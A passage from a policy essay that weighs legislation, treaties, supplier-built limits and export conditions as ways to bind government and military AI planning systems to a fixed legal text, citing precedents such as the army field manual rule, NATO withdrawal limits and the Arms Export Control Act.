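O'Keefe and colleagues want legislation to require that government AI agents follow the law. A legislature is also the most legitimate body to choose the text such a system applies. Congress has tied the military to a published text before. In 2005 it limited military interrogators to the techniques listed in the army's field manual, and ten years later it extended the rule to the rest of the government. President Bush signed the first law but said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. The executive also writes the manual, so it can change the limits. A law on AI planning systems would need a text the executive cannot edit, and would probably provoke an even stronger presidential objection.

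A president would also probably veto it. It would have a better chance of becoming law if the restraint started only after the next presidential election, because neither party would know whose president it would bind. Congress could also attach the requirement to funding for new systems, although OLC has argued that a spending condition cannot take away a power the Constitution gives the president.

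A treaty could bind rivals as well, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. After *Medellín*, its drafters should also state clearly what effect it has in American law, or Congress should pass a separate statute. The drafters would also have to settle who can withdraw the United States from it. Presidents have claimed the power to withdraw from treaties on their own, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A treaty on defence AI would need the same protection, since the restraint would otherwise last only as long as the president wanted it.

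If neither legislators nor diplomats act, a supplier might build the restraint into its model. This could be the fastest of the three routes, but it has the weakest mandate. The dispute over Anthropic's contract showed how a government may respond to a company that keeps even two limits of its own. A supplier's position would be easier to defend if it based the restraint on a text that many governments had accepted and told customers about it before they signed. The supplier still could not stop a government from buying a different model or training its own.

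Exporters have more influence, and states already accept conditions from them. The American Arms Export Control Act allows foreign governments to use American weapons only for purposes such as internal security, legitimate self-defence and collective action consistent with the UN Charter. After Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor with American-made aircraft in June 1981, the Reagan administration told Congress that Israel might have violated this condition, and it held back deliveries of new fighters until August. The condition did not prevent the attack, and the United States alone judged whether Israel had broken it.

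An exported planning system could instead refuse before the attack. For the buyer, this is the most serious version of the sovereignty objection, because a foreign company, or the government that regulates it, could change how the system interprets the law in a routine update. Buyers have some bargaining power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on AI agents meeting certain standards. A buyer could insist on a text its own parliament had adopted, keep a copy of the system on its own computers, and refuse any update until its own experts had tested it.
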